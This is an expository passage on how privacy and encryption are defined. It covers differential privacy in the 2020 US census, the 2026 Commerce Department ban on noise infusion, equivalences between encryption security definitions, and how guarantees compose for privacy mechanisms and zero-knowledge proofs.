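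In the drug survey, Laplace noise with ε = ln 3 would have a standard deviation of about 1.3 people, compared with 87 for randomized response. Unlike randomized response, though, the Laplace method would leave the office with a list of drug users that someone could steal or demand in court.

Any mechanism whose output depends on the data must use randomness to meet the definition. Suppose an office rounds counts to the nearest ten, so 14 becomes 10 and 15 becomes 20. An attacker who knows that exactly 14 other people in the data have a disease can tell for certain from the published figure whether Ann has it too. No value of epsilon permits that, because the probability of publishing 20 is one if Ann has the disease and zero if she doesn't.

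Rounding to the nearest ten has a typical error of about 2.9, almost the same as Laplace noise with ε = 0.5, and rounding errors can accumulate. If a town has 1,000 blocks with four residents each, every block rounds to zero, so the rounded counts add up to zero. With Laplace noise, the sum would be close to 4,000, with a standard deviation of about 89. An office can publish the town's total separately, but that doesn't help someone who needs to combine blocks into a new area, such as a voting district.

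### The 2020 census

The Census Bureau first used differential privacy in 2008, for a map of where people live and work. It adopted the method for the 2020 census after reconstructing individual records from its own 2010 tables. Desfontaines says the Bureau compared several ways of preventing such reconstruction and chose differential privacy because it preserved the most useful information, not because of its mathematical elegance.

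The Bureau added noise to counts at every level from the nation down to the block. Its software then adjusted the noisy counts into non-negative whole numbers that added up correctly. This step, called post-processing, cannot weaken the guarantee because it doesn't use the original data again. The Bureau left each state's total population exact because it determines how many seats the state has in Congress. It also left the number of housing units in each block exact.

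Every additional statistic about the same people adds to the privacy loss, so the Bureau had to set a total epsilon and divide it among the tables. In April 2021 it published trial data, based on the 2010 census, with an epsilon of 12.2. Data users complained about the errors, and in June the Bureau raised the total to 19.61 for the data used to draw voting districts, with 17.14 for data on people and 2.47 for data on housing.

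Some complaints were about the adjustment. If no members of an ethnic group live on a block, the noisy count may be 3 or −3, but the software has to replace −3 with a non-negative number. Small counts therefore tend to rise, and larger ones have to fall to keep the totals consistent. Some blocks appeared to have children but no adults. Christopher Kenny, Kosuke Imai and colleagues used the trial data to study voting districts and found that the system undercounted racially or politically mixed precincts. They also warned that the errors would probably prevent states from making district populations as equal as courts required.

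Aloni Cohen, Moon Duchin and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion, finding from reconstructed data for Texas that mapmakers could still balance populations tolerably well and detect racially polarized voting. The disagreement is partly about how much error is tolerable. Errors tend to cancel when blocks are combined into districts, but a rule that two districts must have exactly the same population allows no error. Alabama sued to stop the system and eventually dropped the case, according to Connecticut Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026). States across the country then drew their districts with the noisy data.

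Kenny and colleagues also found that the protected data still allowed accurate guesses at a person's race from their name and address. This is a fair criticism of anyone who expected the system to meet Dalenius's goal, but it doesn't show a failure of differential privacy, which permits inferences from the make-up of a neighbourhood as long as they hardly depend on the person's own census form.

Steven Ruggles, the historical demographer who had questioned the Bureau's reconstruction experiment, argued with his colleagues that the law forbids the Bureau to reveal who gave which answers, but doesn't require it to hide people's characteristics if nobody can tell whose they are. On that view, the Bureau gave up accuracy for protection that Congress had never asked for. Whether the Bureau can reveal characteristics without revealing whose they are depends on how easily an attacker can attach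 names to them, and reconstruction attacks are meant to show that this is often easy.

### How large can epsilon be?

An epsilon of 17.14 guarantees very little protection. It allows an attacker's odds of being right to rise by a factor of e^17.14, or about 28 million. An attacker who began with one chance in a million could end up 96 percent sure.

This is only an upper limit. The 17.14 covers every table at every level, and an attacker would have to combine all of them perfectly against one person to gain that much. According to Desfontaines, the Bureau chose its parameters to keep as much useful information as possible at an acceptable level of protection, not to obtain a rock-solid guarantee. That seems a reasonable way to run a census, but the case for its safety then rests largely on how known attacks perform against the data. Differential privacy was supposed to remove the need for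 such evidence. The definition still has some value at this epsilon, because it gives an exact account of the noise and a limit that the Bureau can tighten.

Technology companies have faced the same criticism. In 2014 Google began using a form of randomized response in its Chrome browser to collect statistics about users' settings, partly to detect software that changed people's home pages without permission. Apple announced a similar system in 2016 to learn things such as which emoji people used. A team including Jun Tang and Aleksandra Korolova examined Apple's software the next year. Each item that a device sent had an epsilon of only 1 or 2, but the software allowed a total of up to 16, renewed every day. Apple disputed the calculation.

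An epsilon therefore means little unless people also know what it protects. NIST made this a central point of its guidelines for evaluating differential privacy, published in March 2025. A company might protect each trip a customer takes, or all of that customer's data. The first guarantee is much weaker for someone who travels every day, even if epsilon is the same. The guidelines also address whom people must trust with the original data and whether the software is correct. They do not set one safe value of epsilon for all uses.

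No calculation can determine the right epsilon, because it depends on how much lost accuracy privacy is worth. Hart (2026) argues in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* that Census Bureau staff had long presented the choice as technical when it was a policy decision. He heads the Data Foundation, a group that promotes the use of data in government. Differential privacy makes the trade-off explicit, which also gives politicians something specific to object to.

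### The ban on noise

On 4 June 2026 the US government banned differential privacy for official economic and population statistics. The ban is in the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), or DAO 216-26, an order to the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA). Both bureaus are part of the department, as is NIST.

The order describes noise infusion as modifying a dataset by adding random values, and states that "any use of noise infusion is inconsistent with the Department's policies". The two agencies must instead prefer coarsening, publishing less detail by rounding, grouping or using ranges. They may suppress figures only as a last resort, when coarsening is illegal or would substantially defeat a product's accuracy or usefulness. The order makes accuracy and objectivity a primary objective but doesn't override any law, so the agencies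 must still keep individual responses confidential.

The order rules out differential privacy without naming it, because differential privacy requires randomness. It also applies to much older methods. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) counts synthetic data and swapping, which the Bureau had used since 1990, as noise. Hart reports that the Bureau will still consider random rounding for individual products, but not for the 2030 census. In a common form of random rounding, a count of 10 always stays at 10, while a count of 11 becomes 20 one time in ten. Anyone who sees 20 knows that the true count wasn't 10, so this version meets the relaxed definition only with a δ of at least 0.1, which is far too large to protect anyone.

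The Census Bureau attributes the change to concerns that noise made statistics less accurate and less trustworthy. According to Hart, George Cook, its acting director, told statisticians at a conference in Boston that the order was a "fairly blunt statement" that the Bureau would publish more or less what it collected. Officials there also argued that users can see when figures are rounded or missing and allow for it, but can't see the noise in a particular number. That is true of a single figure, though an office using differential privacy can publish the exact distribution of its noise without weakening the protection.

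The BEA says it was about to adopt noise before the order. It now uses rounding and grouping, which it says lets it publish more data. It appears to be comparing them with its older methods, not with the noise it had planned to use.

Political groups opposed differential privacy for their own reasons. America First Legal, co-founded by President Trump's adviser Stephen Miller, sued in 2025 to force the release of new 2020 census results without differential privacy, as Connecticut Public reports. A court ruled that the suit had come too late, and the group filed it again. The Center for Renewing America, founded by the White House budget director, Russell Vought, had complained that even if the census asked about citizenship, "it will be impossible to ascertain the status of individuals" under differential privacy. Dwork and her co-signatories quote this complaint in their protest against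 the order and reply that the law requires the Bureau to prevent such identification, and makes it a crime to publish data from which someone's answers can be identified.

Their main objection is technical. The Bureau adopted noise because users wanted more detail than it could safely publish with coarsening and suppression. They cite an example from the economist Nathan Goldschlag, in which a county has two breweries. If the Bureau publishes their exact combined employment, either owner can subtract their own staff and learn the competitor's figure. If the Bureau withholds the total, someone thinking of opening a third brewery has no information about the market. Desfontaines adds that reconstruction is much easier when every published figure is known to be exact.

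Dwork and her co-signatories also accuse the department of acting for political reasons and bypassing legally required procedures. Census officials denied that the order had political aims, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026). The technical objection doesn't depend on whether either accusation is true.

The likely losses are large for detailed data. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) cites a Bureau simulation of its Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which describe employment and pay in small areas. In the simulation, the Bureau could release only 10 percent of the indicator data it now publishes if it stopped adding noise. The indicators rely on data from the states, and about a dozen of the state agreements require noise,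 so the Bureau will keep adding it to the indicators until those agreements are renegotiated.

Data for voting districts may be worse affected. The last such data without noise came from the 1980 census, according to Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *“Data Privacy” Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026). Those data had much less detail on race and geography, and didn't show how many residents were old enough to vote. John Abowd, the Bureau's former chief scientist, told Aspen Public Radio (2026) that the plans for 2030 "will have to be completely redesigned".

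### What officials conceded

At the Boston conference on 2 August, Cook and two colleagues answered questions about the order for more than an hour. Michael Hawes, who chaired the session, said, "There will be consequences. That's unavoidable." Officials accepted that the Bureau could not improve accuracy, detail and confidentiality all at once. They said their interpretation of the confidentiality laws had not changed, which means the Bureau must give up detail. The Census Bureau later acknowledged in writing that the permitted methods can reduce what it publishes, especially about small areas and small groups.

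Accounts of the session differ on how much the Bureau will stop publishing. Hart, who was there, reported that the Bureau would not discontinue any statistical products. Talking Points Memo, relying on audience members' notes, reported that the Bureau would stop publishing entire data sets. Both could be right if a product continues under the same name with fewer tables.

Officials also left open how the Bureau will measure the risk to individuals once it stops using differential privacy, which Hart listed among the unanswered questions. The order does not define what an attacker must be unable to learn from all the tables together.

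The first visible effect was a delay to the American Community Survey, which asks a sample of households each year about matters such as income, housing and health insurance. Governments use the results to distribute money. On 4 August the Bureau postponed the survey's one-year estimates indefinitely. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organizations, blamed the order and urged the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to resolve the problem. The estimates came out on 29 October, the survey's first release under the new policy, according to the Census State Data Centers (2026).

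That release was a fairly easy test. The Census Bureau (2026) publishes the main one-year estimates only for places with at least 65,000 people, and a shorter set for places with at least 20,000. The five-year estimates cover much smaller places, where the privacy risk and the possible loss of detail are greater. On 4 December the Census Bureau (2026) said it was working towards publishing them in January 2027.

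As of December 2026 the ban remains in force, but the survey won't fully comply until 2029. The Bureau plans to publish sample tables for the 2030 census in mid-to-late 2027 and to use public comments on them to make decisions in 2028. The 2020 data remain available with their noise, because the order applies only to new products.

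## Is it evidence for a definition that independent ones turn out equivalent?

Part of the dispute over census data is whether differential privacy is the right definition of privacy. Cryptographers faced a similar question about encryption in the 1980s, when they had three definitions of a secure scheme. No theorem can show that a mathematical definition captures an informal idea like secrecy. Robert Sloan, then Micali's student at MIT, thought the best answer would be a proof that the three definitions were equivalent. He gave such a proof in *The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Public-key Cryptosystems* (1986), and Micali, Charles Rackoff and Sloan published the comparison in 1988.

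### Security as compression

Two of the definitions were Goldwasser and Micali's semantic security and indistinguishability. Andrew Yao based the third on information theory, which measures the information in a message by how far someone can compress it. Suppose Alice wants to tell Bob a long series of messages, both of them already have the ciphertexts, and both can do only efficient computations. If the ciphertexts reveal anything useful, Alice can send a shorter description and Bob can use the ciphertexts to work out the rest. A scheme is secure in Yao's sense if having the ciphertexts never reduces the average number of bits Alice has to send by more than a negligible amount.

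Rackoff proved that a scheme that meets Yao's definition also has indistinguishability. Suppose an adversary can tell encryptions of "buy" from encryptions of "sell" with 51 percent accuracy, and Alice wants to send Bob a series of 100,000 such messages, each equally likely to be either. She needs 100,000 bits if Bob doesn't have the ciphertexts. If he does, she can tell him whether each message is the same as the next, which takes 99,999 bits. That leaves two candidates for the series, one the opposite of the other. Bob runs the adversary on every ciphertext and chooses the candidate that agrees with most of its guesses. He picks the wrong one with probability at most about two in a billion. Alice has saved one bit, which is enough to violate the definition.

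To prove the converse, Sloan supposes that the ciphertexts help Alice compress her messages, then replaces them one at a time with encryptions of something unrelated. After the last replacement, the ciphertexts can't help any more, so some single replacement must make Alice's description longer or Bob's decoding less reliable. An adversary can check for that change to tell which of two messages a ciphertext contains.

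The definitions were not equivalent as first published, because Goldwasser and Micali had allowed a scheme to depend on how likely each message was. Sloan describes a scheme for random 100-bit messages that securely encrypts every message except all zeros and all ones, which it sends unchanged. An adversary in the indistinguishability game can choose those two messages and win. But a random message is one of these two with probability 2⁻⁹⁹, so the scheme still meets the other two definitions. Sloan therefore required a scheme to be secure however likely each message was, which made all three definitions equivalent.

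Sloan chose this requirement partly because it made the definitions equivalent. This weakens the argument, because definitions that someone has adjusted until they agree are not fully independent evidence. But he also chose it for the practical reason that cryptographers were already trying to design schemes that were secure for all messages, and Goldwasser and Micali's own scheme met the stricter requirement.

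### Encrypting a dummy message

The equivalence that matters most in practice is between indistinguishability, which designers usually prove, and semantic security, which users want. Trevisan (2009) proves it in about a page in *Notes for Lecture 2*.

Suppose first that an adversary can tell encryptions of two messages apart with advantage 0.2, so the scheme lacks indistinguishability. If the sender chooses between the messages by tossing a coin, the adversary identifies the chosen one 60 percent of the time, whereas nobody can do better than 50 percent without the ciphertext. The scheme is therefore not semantically secure either.

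The other direction uses a simulator. Let A be an efficient algorithm that tries to compute some fact f(m) about a message m from its ciphertext and whatever A already knows. An algorithm B can attempt the same without the ciphertext:

1. B generates a key of its own.
2. B encrypts a dummy message of the same length as m, such as a string of zeros.
3. B runs A on this ciphertext, along with what A already knew about m, and gives A's answer.

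Suppose A is right 70 percent of the time on real ciphertexts and B is right 60 percent of the time. Then for some message m, A finds f(m) at least 10 percentage points more often from encryptions of m than from encryptions of zeros. An adversary could tell these two kinds of ciphertext apart with advantage 0.1 by running A and checking whether the answer is f(m). Indistinguishability rules that out, so B must do almost as well as A. This argument works even if f is impossible to compute, because the adversary only needs the value of f for one message, and that value can be written into its code.

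Dodis and Ruhl (1999) say in *GM-Security and Semantic Security Revisited* that Goldwasser and Micali's original proof was so complex that teachers almost never presented it, which led people to think that the two definitions were very different. They found a short proof by considering only facts that an adversary could check. Their proof also preserves more of the adversary's advantage. If an adversary has an advantage of 1/1,000 in computing a fact, the original proof gives it an advantage of about one in a million in the game, while theirs gives it 1/2,000.

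Reyzin writes that the equivalence surprises many people, and that such results show cryptographers have a robust understanding of what secure encryption means. But the proofs are short, which suggests that these two definitions were closely related from the start. The equivalence of Yao's definition is better evidence because Yao started from a different idea, compression.

### Where stronger definitions agree

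All three definitions assume an adversary who only listens. *Relations Among Notions of Security for Public-Key Encryption Schemes* (Bellare, Desai and colleagues, 1998) compares definitions for more powerful adversaries. It combines each of two goals, indistinguishability and non-malleability, with each of three attacks. Non-malleability means that an adversary can't turn a ciphertext into a different one that encrypts a related message. In the three attacks, the adversary gets no decryptions, gets them only before receiving the target ciphertext, or gets them both before and after.

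They determined, for every pair of the six definitions, whether meeting one guarantees meeting the other. Non-malleability implies indistinguishability under the same attack, because an adversary who can learn about a message can encrypt a related one. Under the strongest attack, indistinguishability also implies non-malleability, because an adversary who can produce a related ciphertext can ask for its decryption and so learn about the original message.

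Under weaker attacks, indistinguishability does not imply non-malleability. Suppose a scheme has indistinguishability when the adversary can get decryptions only before seeing the ciphertext it must attack, and we add a meaningless bit to each ciphertext that the receiver ignores. The new scheme hides messages just as well, but anyone can flip the extra bit to get a different ciphertext for the same message, so the scheme is malleable even by an adversary who gets no decryptions.

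Indistinguishability under the strongest attack implies the other five definitions. Bellare and colleagues took this as support for treating it as the right definition of chosen-ciphertext security, and added that it had already proved more useful for designing protocols. Later work complicated the relations among the other definitions. Phan and Pointcheval (2004) found in *On the Security Notions for Public-Key Encryption Schemes* that no number of decryptions after the attacker receives the target ciphertext can replace even one beforehand, and the reverse is also true.

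### Differential privacy as a test and as a change in belief

Differential privacy also has equivalent forms. Suppose an attacker uses published statistics to test whether Ann's data are in a database. The test raises a false alarm if it reports her data when they are absent. Differential privacy requires that

detection rate ≤ e^ε × false alarm rate + δ

for every possible test, and also for every test in which her data's presence and absence swap roles. With ε = ln 3 and δ = 0, a test with a 5 percent false alarm rate can detect Ann's data at most 15 percent of the time. This is exactly equivalent to the definition, with or without δ, because a test is just a choice of which outputs to treat as a sign that her data are present.

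When δ is zero, differential privacy is equivalent to a limit on how much an output can change an attacker's beliefs. By Bayes' rule, seeing an output multiplies the attacker's odds between two databases by the ratio of the probabilities that each would produce that output. Differential privacy limits this ratio to e^ε when the databases differ only in Ann's data, which is the same as requiring that no output change the odds by more than that factor, whatever the attacker believed before. The equivalence fails when δ is positive. For example, a mechanism that publishes one random person's record can satisfy the definition, but it leaves the attacker certain about that person.

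An attacker who is also unsure about other people can learn more about Ann, for example from a fact that her whole family shares. For such an attacker, it is useful to compare what he believes after seeing the statistics with what he would have believed if the office had replaced Ann's data with something else. Differential privacy with δ = 0 ensures that the probability he gives to any fact differs between the two cases by a factor of at most e^(2ε). This bound implies differential privacy only with a larger ε, so the two definitions are equivalent only up to a constant factor in ε.

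These results explain what epsilon means, but they give the definition little independent support because they follow from it by short calculations. The goals that people proposed separately, including Dalenius's goal, k-anonymity, ℓ-diversity and t-closeness, are not equivalent to differential privacy. The argument from agreement is therefore much weaker for privacy than for encryption.

### The Church–Turing comparison

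The best-known argument of this kind supports the Church–Turing thesis. In the 1930s Alonzo Church and Alan Turing separately defined what someone can calculate by following fixed rules. Church used a notation for functions, and Turing imagined a machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The two definitions cover the same calculations, as do many later ones. Nobody can prove that they capture the informal idea, but most mathematicians believe they do, partly because such different definitions are equivalent.

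There are fewer definitions of encryption, only three, and they are more alike. Goldwasser and Micali proposed two of them, and Yao was working on closely related problems at the same time.

Cryptographers also rely on a stronger version of the thesis when they call an algorithm efficient. A Purdue University course states this version as the claim that all reasonable models of computation are polynomially equivalent, so a definition can use any of them. Quantum computers cast doubt on this claim, because they could factor large numbers efficiently and no known algorithm for ordinary computers can. The equivalent models all described ordinary computers, so their equivalence was not evidence about quantum computers.

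### When the definitions disagree

Functional encryption is a clear case where reasonable definitions are not equivalent. Each key reveals only a chosen function of the encrypted data. For example, a cloud service might hold a key that decrypts photographs containing a particular face and reveals nothing about the others. In *Functional Encryption* (2011), Boneh, Sahai and Waters tried to define security for such schemes both with a game and with a simulator.

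In the game, the adversary chooses two messages, receives an encryption of one of them, and must tell which one was encrypted. It may hold keys, but only ones that give the same result for both messages. Otherwise it could win just by using a key as intended.

Suppose a scheme is supposed to reveal only π(x), where x is the message and π is a function that is easy to compute, hard to invert, and never gives two inputs the same output. A scheme that publishes x hides nothing, yet it passes the game. The rules require the adversary to choose two messages with the same value of π, so it must choose the same message twice and can only guess. The scheme fails the simulator definition, because a simulator given only π(x) would have to invert π to produce x.

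The simulator definition has the opposite problem. Boneh and colleagues proved that no identity-based encryption scheme can meet it unless the simulator can choose the outputs of a random oracle. In identity-based encryption, a sender can use a name or email address as the public key, and an authority issues the secret keys. Their argument was similar to this one. Suppose each secret key is 1,000 bits long, and an adversary receives encryptions of 1,128 random bits addressed to one person, then asks for that person's key. The simulator has to fix the ciphertexts before it learns the bits, and then produce a key that decrypts them correctly. There are only 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible keys for 2¹¹²⁸ possible strings, so it succeeds with probability at most 2⁻¹²⁸.

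The game definition therefore accepts a scheme that hides nothing, while the simulator definition rules out even a fairly simple use of functional encryption. If the simulator can choose the random oracle's outputs, the two definitions are again nearly equivalent for schemes that hide a message but not the rule for who may read it. Boneh and colleagues show how to convert any such scheme that meets the game definition into one that meets the simulator definition. Barbosa and Farshim (2013), in *On the semantic security of functional encryption schemes*, found further shortcomings in these definitions and proposed alternatives.

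Even the established definition of chosen-ciphertext security existed in several versions. The definition bars the adversary from requesting the decryption of the target ciphertext, but the versions differed on details such as whether the ban covers requests made before the adversary received the target. *Subtleties in the Definition of IND-CCA* (Bellare, Hofheinz and Kiltz, 2009) compares four versions and shows that they are not all equivalent for public-key encryption, although they are for key-encapsulation mechanisms, the type of scheme that NIST later standardized as ML-KEM.

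### What equivalent definitions can all miss

Equivalent definitions also have the same gaps. The quadratic residuosity scheme meets all three of the early definitions, but an adversary who can get altered ciphertexts decrypted can break it. None of the three covers side channels, such as how long a computer takes to decrypt.

Another gap appears when someone encrypts a secret key with its own public key, as a backup program might if the key is stored on the disk it is copying. Any secure scheme can be changed so that the sender transmits the message unencrypted if it is the matching secret key. The changed scheme still meets the definitions, because no efficient adversary can find the secret key and choose it as a message. But anyone who reads the encrypted backup gets the key. Sloan noticed in 1986 that the usual security proofs did not cover such messages.

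Longer cycles, such as when two people each encrypt their secret key with the other's public key, took more work to settle. Cash, Green and Hohenberger recount in *New Definitions and Separations for Circular Security* that for a long time nobody knew of a scheme that met the standard definition but was unsafe in such a cycle. Acar, Belenkiy, Bellare and Cash eventually constructed one using an additional hardness assumption.

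### Judging a definition by its use

In *Constructing Cryptographic Definitions*, Rogaway (2012) argues that people invent definitions to serve a research community, rather than discover them, and that the best test of a definition is how much interesting work it leads to. NP-completeness does extremely well by this test, since by 1995 more than 6,000 papers a year used the term.

In the late 1990s Rogaway and his colleagues adapted Goldwasser and Micali's definition to encryption with a shared key, and he thought there was only one reasonable way to do it. He later came to prefer a definition in which encryption uses no randomness of its own, takes an extra input that changes with each message, and detects tampering. Wi-Fi networks now use a scheme of this kind. Rogaway thinks theorists could have found this definition ten or twenty years earlier by studying what engineers were already trying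 to build. Proving the older definitions equivalent would not have led them to it, because those definitions all took the same view of what an encryption scheme is.

The use of a definition can also be misleading evidence for it. In 2012 three researchers proposed a security definition for schemes that encrypt a long message piece by piece. Such schemes were supposed to remain secure even if the sender accidentally reused an input meant to be used only once. Two years later, a dozen entries in an international competition claimed to meet the definition. Rogaway and his colleagues then showed that meeting it did not guarantee the privacy people expected when such an input was reused.

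The verdict can also change over time. Rogaway wrote in 2012 that zero-knowledge proofs had profoundly influenced theorists but had little effect on cryptographic practice. Zcash, a cryptocurrency that uses zero-knowledge proofs, launched four years later.

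## What happens to a guarantee when it is used many times or combined with others?

Most of the definitions so far describe a single ciphertext, proof or set of statistics. In practice, a server encrypts millions of messages, and many organizations publish data about the same people without consulting each other. Composition refers to what remains of a guarantee when people use a scheme repeatedly or combine it with other schemes.

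Repeated use weakens an encryption guarantee very little. If no efficient adversary has an advantage above 2⁻⁴⁰ against one ciphertext, then none has an advantage above about one in a million against a million ciphertexts, which can be proved by replacing the messages one at a time. Privacy schemes start with much weaker protection, so repeated use matters more.

### Two safe tables

*Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) describes two hypothetical hospitals in one city. Each publishes a k-anonymous table, in which every patient looks like several others. Alice's employer knows that she is 28, lives in ZIP code 13012 and recently visited both hospitals. Four patients in the first table fit this description, and they have AIDS, heart disease or a viral infection. Six patients in the second table fit it, and they have AIDS, tuberculosis,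 flu or cancer. Only AIDS appears on both lists, so the employer learns Alice's diagnosis, and neither hospital could have found this problem by checking its own table.

To measure how often this would happen, Ganta and his colleagues drew two samples from a census database that had 5,000 people in common. They treated occupation as the secret and made each sample 5-anonymous. Comparing the samples revealed the exact occupation of about 12 percent of the shared people. In a second database, which distinguished 247 occupations instead of 14, the figure was about 60 percent. For about 95 percent of the people in the second database, comparing the samples narrowed the possible occupations to four or fewer.

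The experiment assumed that an attacker can always tell which group a person is in, but for one common method of forming groups, a simple rule found the right group only about 70 percent of the time. ℓ-diversity and t-closeness reduced the damage but didn't prevent it, because two varied lists can still have just one entry in common. Both requirements also made the groups much larger. In the second database, one diversity requirement raised the average group size from 45 people to nearly 450.

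Ganta and colleagues don't call this a flaw in the schemes, since nobody had designed them for independent releases. But a hospital can't know what others will publish next year, so it needs a guarantee that holds whatever they publish.

### Two short proofs

Differential privacy provides one, and the proofs take only a few lines. The first is about post-processing, any further computation on an output that does not use the original data. Suppose a mechanism M satisfies differential privacy with parameter ε, and someone applies a function f to its output. Let T be any set of final results, and let S be the set of outputs that f turns into something in T. Then

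Pr[f(M(D)) ∈ T] = Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] = e^ε × Pr[f(M(D′)) ∈ T].

So f(M(D)) has the same guarantee as M(D). If f makes random choices, the inequality holds for each possible choice and therefore on average. The guarantee therefore applies to every method of analysing the published figures.

The second proof is about two releases, with parameters ε₁ and ε₂. Suppose the first produces a and the second produces b. The probability of getting both from database D is

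Pr[a from D] × Pr[b from D, given a].

Replacing D with D′ multiplies the first factor by at most e^ε₁ and the second by at most e^ε₂, so it multiplies the product by at most e^(ε₁+ε₂). Summing over all pairs (a, b) in a set gives the same limit for the set's probability. The proof works even if someone chooses the second question after seeing the first answer. This result, called basic composition, implies that m releases, each with parameter ε, together have a privacy parameter of at most mε.

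The releases must use independent noise. Suppose an office publishes the number of patients with a disease, then the number excluding Ann, and adds the same random number to both. Each figure is safe alone, and the second doesn't depend on Ann's data. But subtracting one from the other cancels the noise and reveals whether she has the disease.

If Alice's two hospitals each published statistics with ε = 0.1 and independent noise, the combined ε would be 0.2. Together, the two releases could multiply an attacker's odds between two possible versions of her data by at most 1.22, even if the hospitals did not coordinate. If one hospital published a k-anonymous table instead, that table might still expose her, but the other hospital's statistics would add little to the damage.

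### Privacy as a budget

With δ = 0, a total of mε is the best possible general bound, as Smith (2025) explains in *Advanced Composition*. But the worst case is extremely unlikely. Suppose Ann answers the same yes-or-no question 100 times by randomized response, with fresh coin tosses each time and ε = 0.1. Each answer has a 52.5 percent chance of being true. A true answer multiplies the attacker's odds of being right by e^0.1, and a false one divides them by it. The odds can rise by the full factor of e^10, or about 22,000, only if all 100 answers are true, which has a probability of about one in 10²⁸.

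In 2010 Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan used this observation to prove advanced composition. If we accept a small δ, then m releases with parameter ε have a total of at most

ε√(2m ln(1/δ)) + mε(e^ε − 1).

For 100 releases with ε = 0.1 and δ of one in a million, the first term is about 5.26 and the second about 1.05, which add up to about 6.3 instead of the basic total of 10. For 1,000 releases, the formula gives about 27 instead of 100. For only ten, it gives 1.8, which is worse than the basic total of 1. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2015) established the exact limit, which is about 4.8 for the 100 releases.

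Because the losses add up, a publisher can treat privacy as a budget. Suppose it allows a total epsilon of 1 and divides it equally among the counts it publishes, using basic composition. With ten counts, each gets 0.1 and needs noise with a standard deviation of about 14. With 100 counts, each gets 0.01 and the standard deviation rises to about 141. *Composition of Differential Privacy* (2022) points out that giving more of the budget to one part of a system leaves less for the others, so the designer has to judge which parts matter most.

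No definition could avoid such a limit, because Dinur and Nissim's attack recovers almost everyone's data from enough answers that are sufficiently accurate. Differential privacy lets a publisher calculate how much protection is left, but it doesn't make anyone stop when the privacy budget runs out, and a budget that renews every day gives little long-term protection. Nobody adds up a person's privacy losses across all the organizations that hold data about them.

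### Zero-knowledge proofs side by side

Strong definitions can also fail under composition. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff's original definition of zero-knowledge did not guarantee that a proof stayed zero-knowledge when repeated. Goldreich and Krawczyk proved this in *On the Composition of Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems* with a contrived protocol that uses a set of strings no efficient algorithm can find or tell apart from random strings.

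The verifier sends the prover a random string. If the string is special, the prover reveals a secret, and otherwise the prover replies with a special string. One conversation is harmless, because the verifier has almost no chance of sending a special string, and the reply looks random. But in a second conversation, the verifier can send back the string it received and get the secret.

The prover in this example has unlimited computing power. *Composition of Zero-Knowledge Proofs with Efficient Provers* (Birrell and Vadhan, 2009) shows that when provers are efficient, the original definition's guarantee still holds after a fixed number of repetitions. In the general case, proofs remain zero-knowledge when run one after another if they meet the stronger 1989 definition, which gives the verifier an extra input. The odd protocol doesn't meet that definition because the verifier might already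 know a special string.

Zero-knowledge protocols do not always remain zero-knowledge when run at the same time. Goldreich and Krawczyk constructed two protocols that each meet the stronger definition. Both use numbered sets of special strings, with far too many sets for a verifier to know a string from each. In the first protocol, the prover names a set at random and reveals a secret if the verifier sends back a string from it. In the second, the verifier names a set and the prover sends a string from it. A verifier running both at once can wait for the first prover to name a set, ask the second for a string from that set, and send the string to the first, which then reveals the secret.

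This example is also artificial, but running proofs in parallel is useful because it saves time. The proof that 23 is a quadratic residue needs many rounds, and a prover could send the first messages of all of them together. But the simulator has to guess the verifier's questions. With 20 rounds in parallel, it must guess all 20 at once, which takes about a million attempts, instead of two per round when the rounds run one after another. With 128 rounds in parallel, it would need about 2¹²⁸ attempts.

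Goldreich and Krawczyk proved that no simulator of the usual kind, which works with any verifier without examining its program, can solve this problem. If a proof has only three messages and a negligible chance of error, such a simulator exists only when an efficient algorithm could decide whether the statement is true without the proof. This rules out the standard way of proving the parallel proofs safe, but it doesn't show that they leak anything. Designers can avoid this limit with protocols that use more messages and let the verifier keep some of its coin tosses secret at first.

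### Security alongside unknown protocols

Adding each new danger to the definition would make it longer and longer, and it would still cover only the dangers people had thought of. *Universally Composable Security* (Canetti, 2001) instead defines security for a single run of a protocol so that any protocol meeting the definition stays secure in any surroundings.

The definition begins with an ideal process. In a sealed-bid auction, for instance, everyone would give their bids to a perfectly honest auctioneer, who would announce only the winner and the price. A real protocol is secure if an attacker can do no damage that would be impossible in the ideal process. Earlier definitions compared the two processes only by their inputs at the start and their outputs at the end. Canetti added an environment, an algorithm that represents everything outside the protocol, including its users and any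 other protocols running at the same time. The environment can exchange information with the attacker at any moment. For every attacker, there must be a simulator that makes the ideal process indistinguishable from the real one to every efficient environment.

This covers the attack on the two zero-knowledge protocols, in which the verifier carried information from one conversation to the other before either had finished. Canetti proved that a protocol that meets the definition can replace the ideal process inside any larger system, with any number of copies running, and he called this property universal composability.

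But the simulator can't rewind the environment as it could rewind a verifier, so, as with Fiat and Shamir's single-message proofs, it needs some other ability that a cheating prover lacks.

Designers provide this power through a set-up assumption, such as a random string that a trusted source publishes and everyone uses. In the security proof, the simulator generates the string itself and can hide a trapdoor in it. *Universally Composable Two-Party and Multi-Party Secure Computation* (Canetti, Lindell and colleagues, 2002) used such a string and standard hardness assumptions to build universally composable protocols for a very wide range of tasks. The guarantee then depends on nobody knowing a trapdoor in the real string, much as Zcash's first proofs depended on at least one participant destroying their share of a secret.

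### Properties as axioms

Kifer and Lin (2012), in *An Axiomatic View of Statistical Privacy and Utility*, proposed using properties of this kind to screen definitions of privacy. They suggested two axioms that almost every definition should satisfy. The first is that post-processing an acceptable output must give another acceptable output. The second, convexity, is that choosing at random between two acceptable mechanisms, without looking at the data, must also be acceptable. Composition is not one of their axioms.

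k-anonymity fails the first axiom. If someone replaces every birth date and ZIP code in a k-anonymous table with random numbers, the table reveals less than before. But each record is now unique, so the table is no longer k-anonymous.

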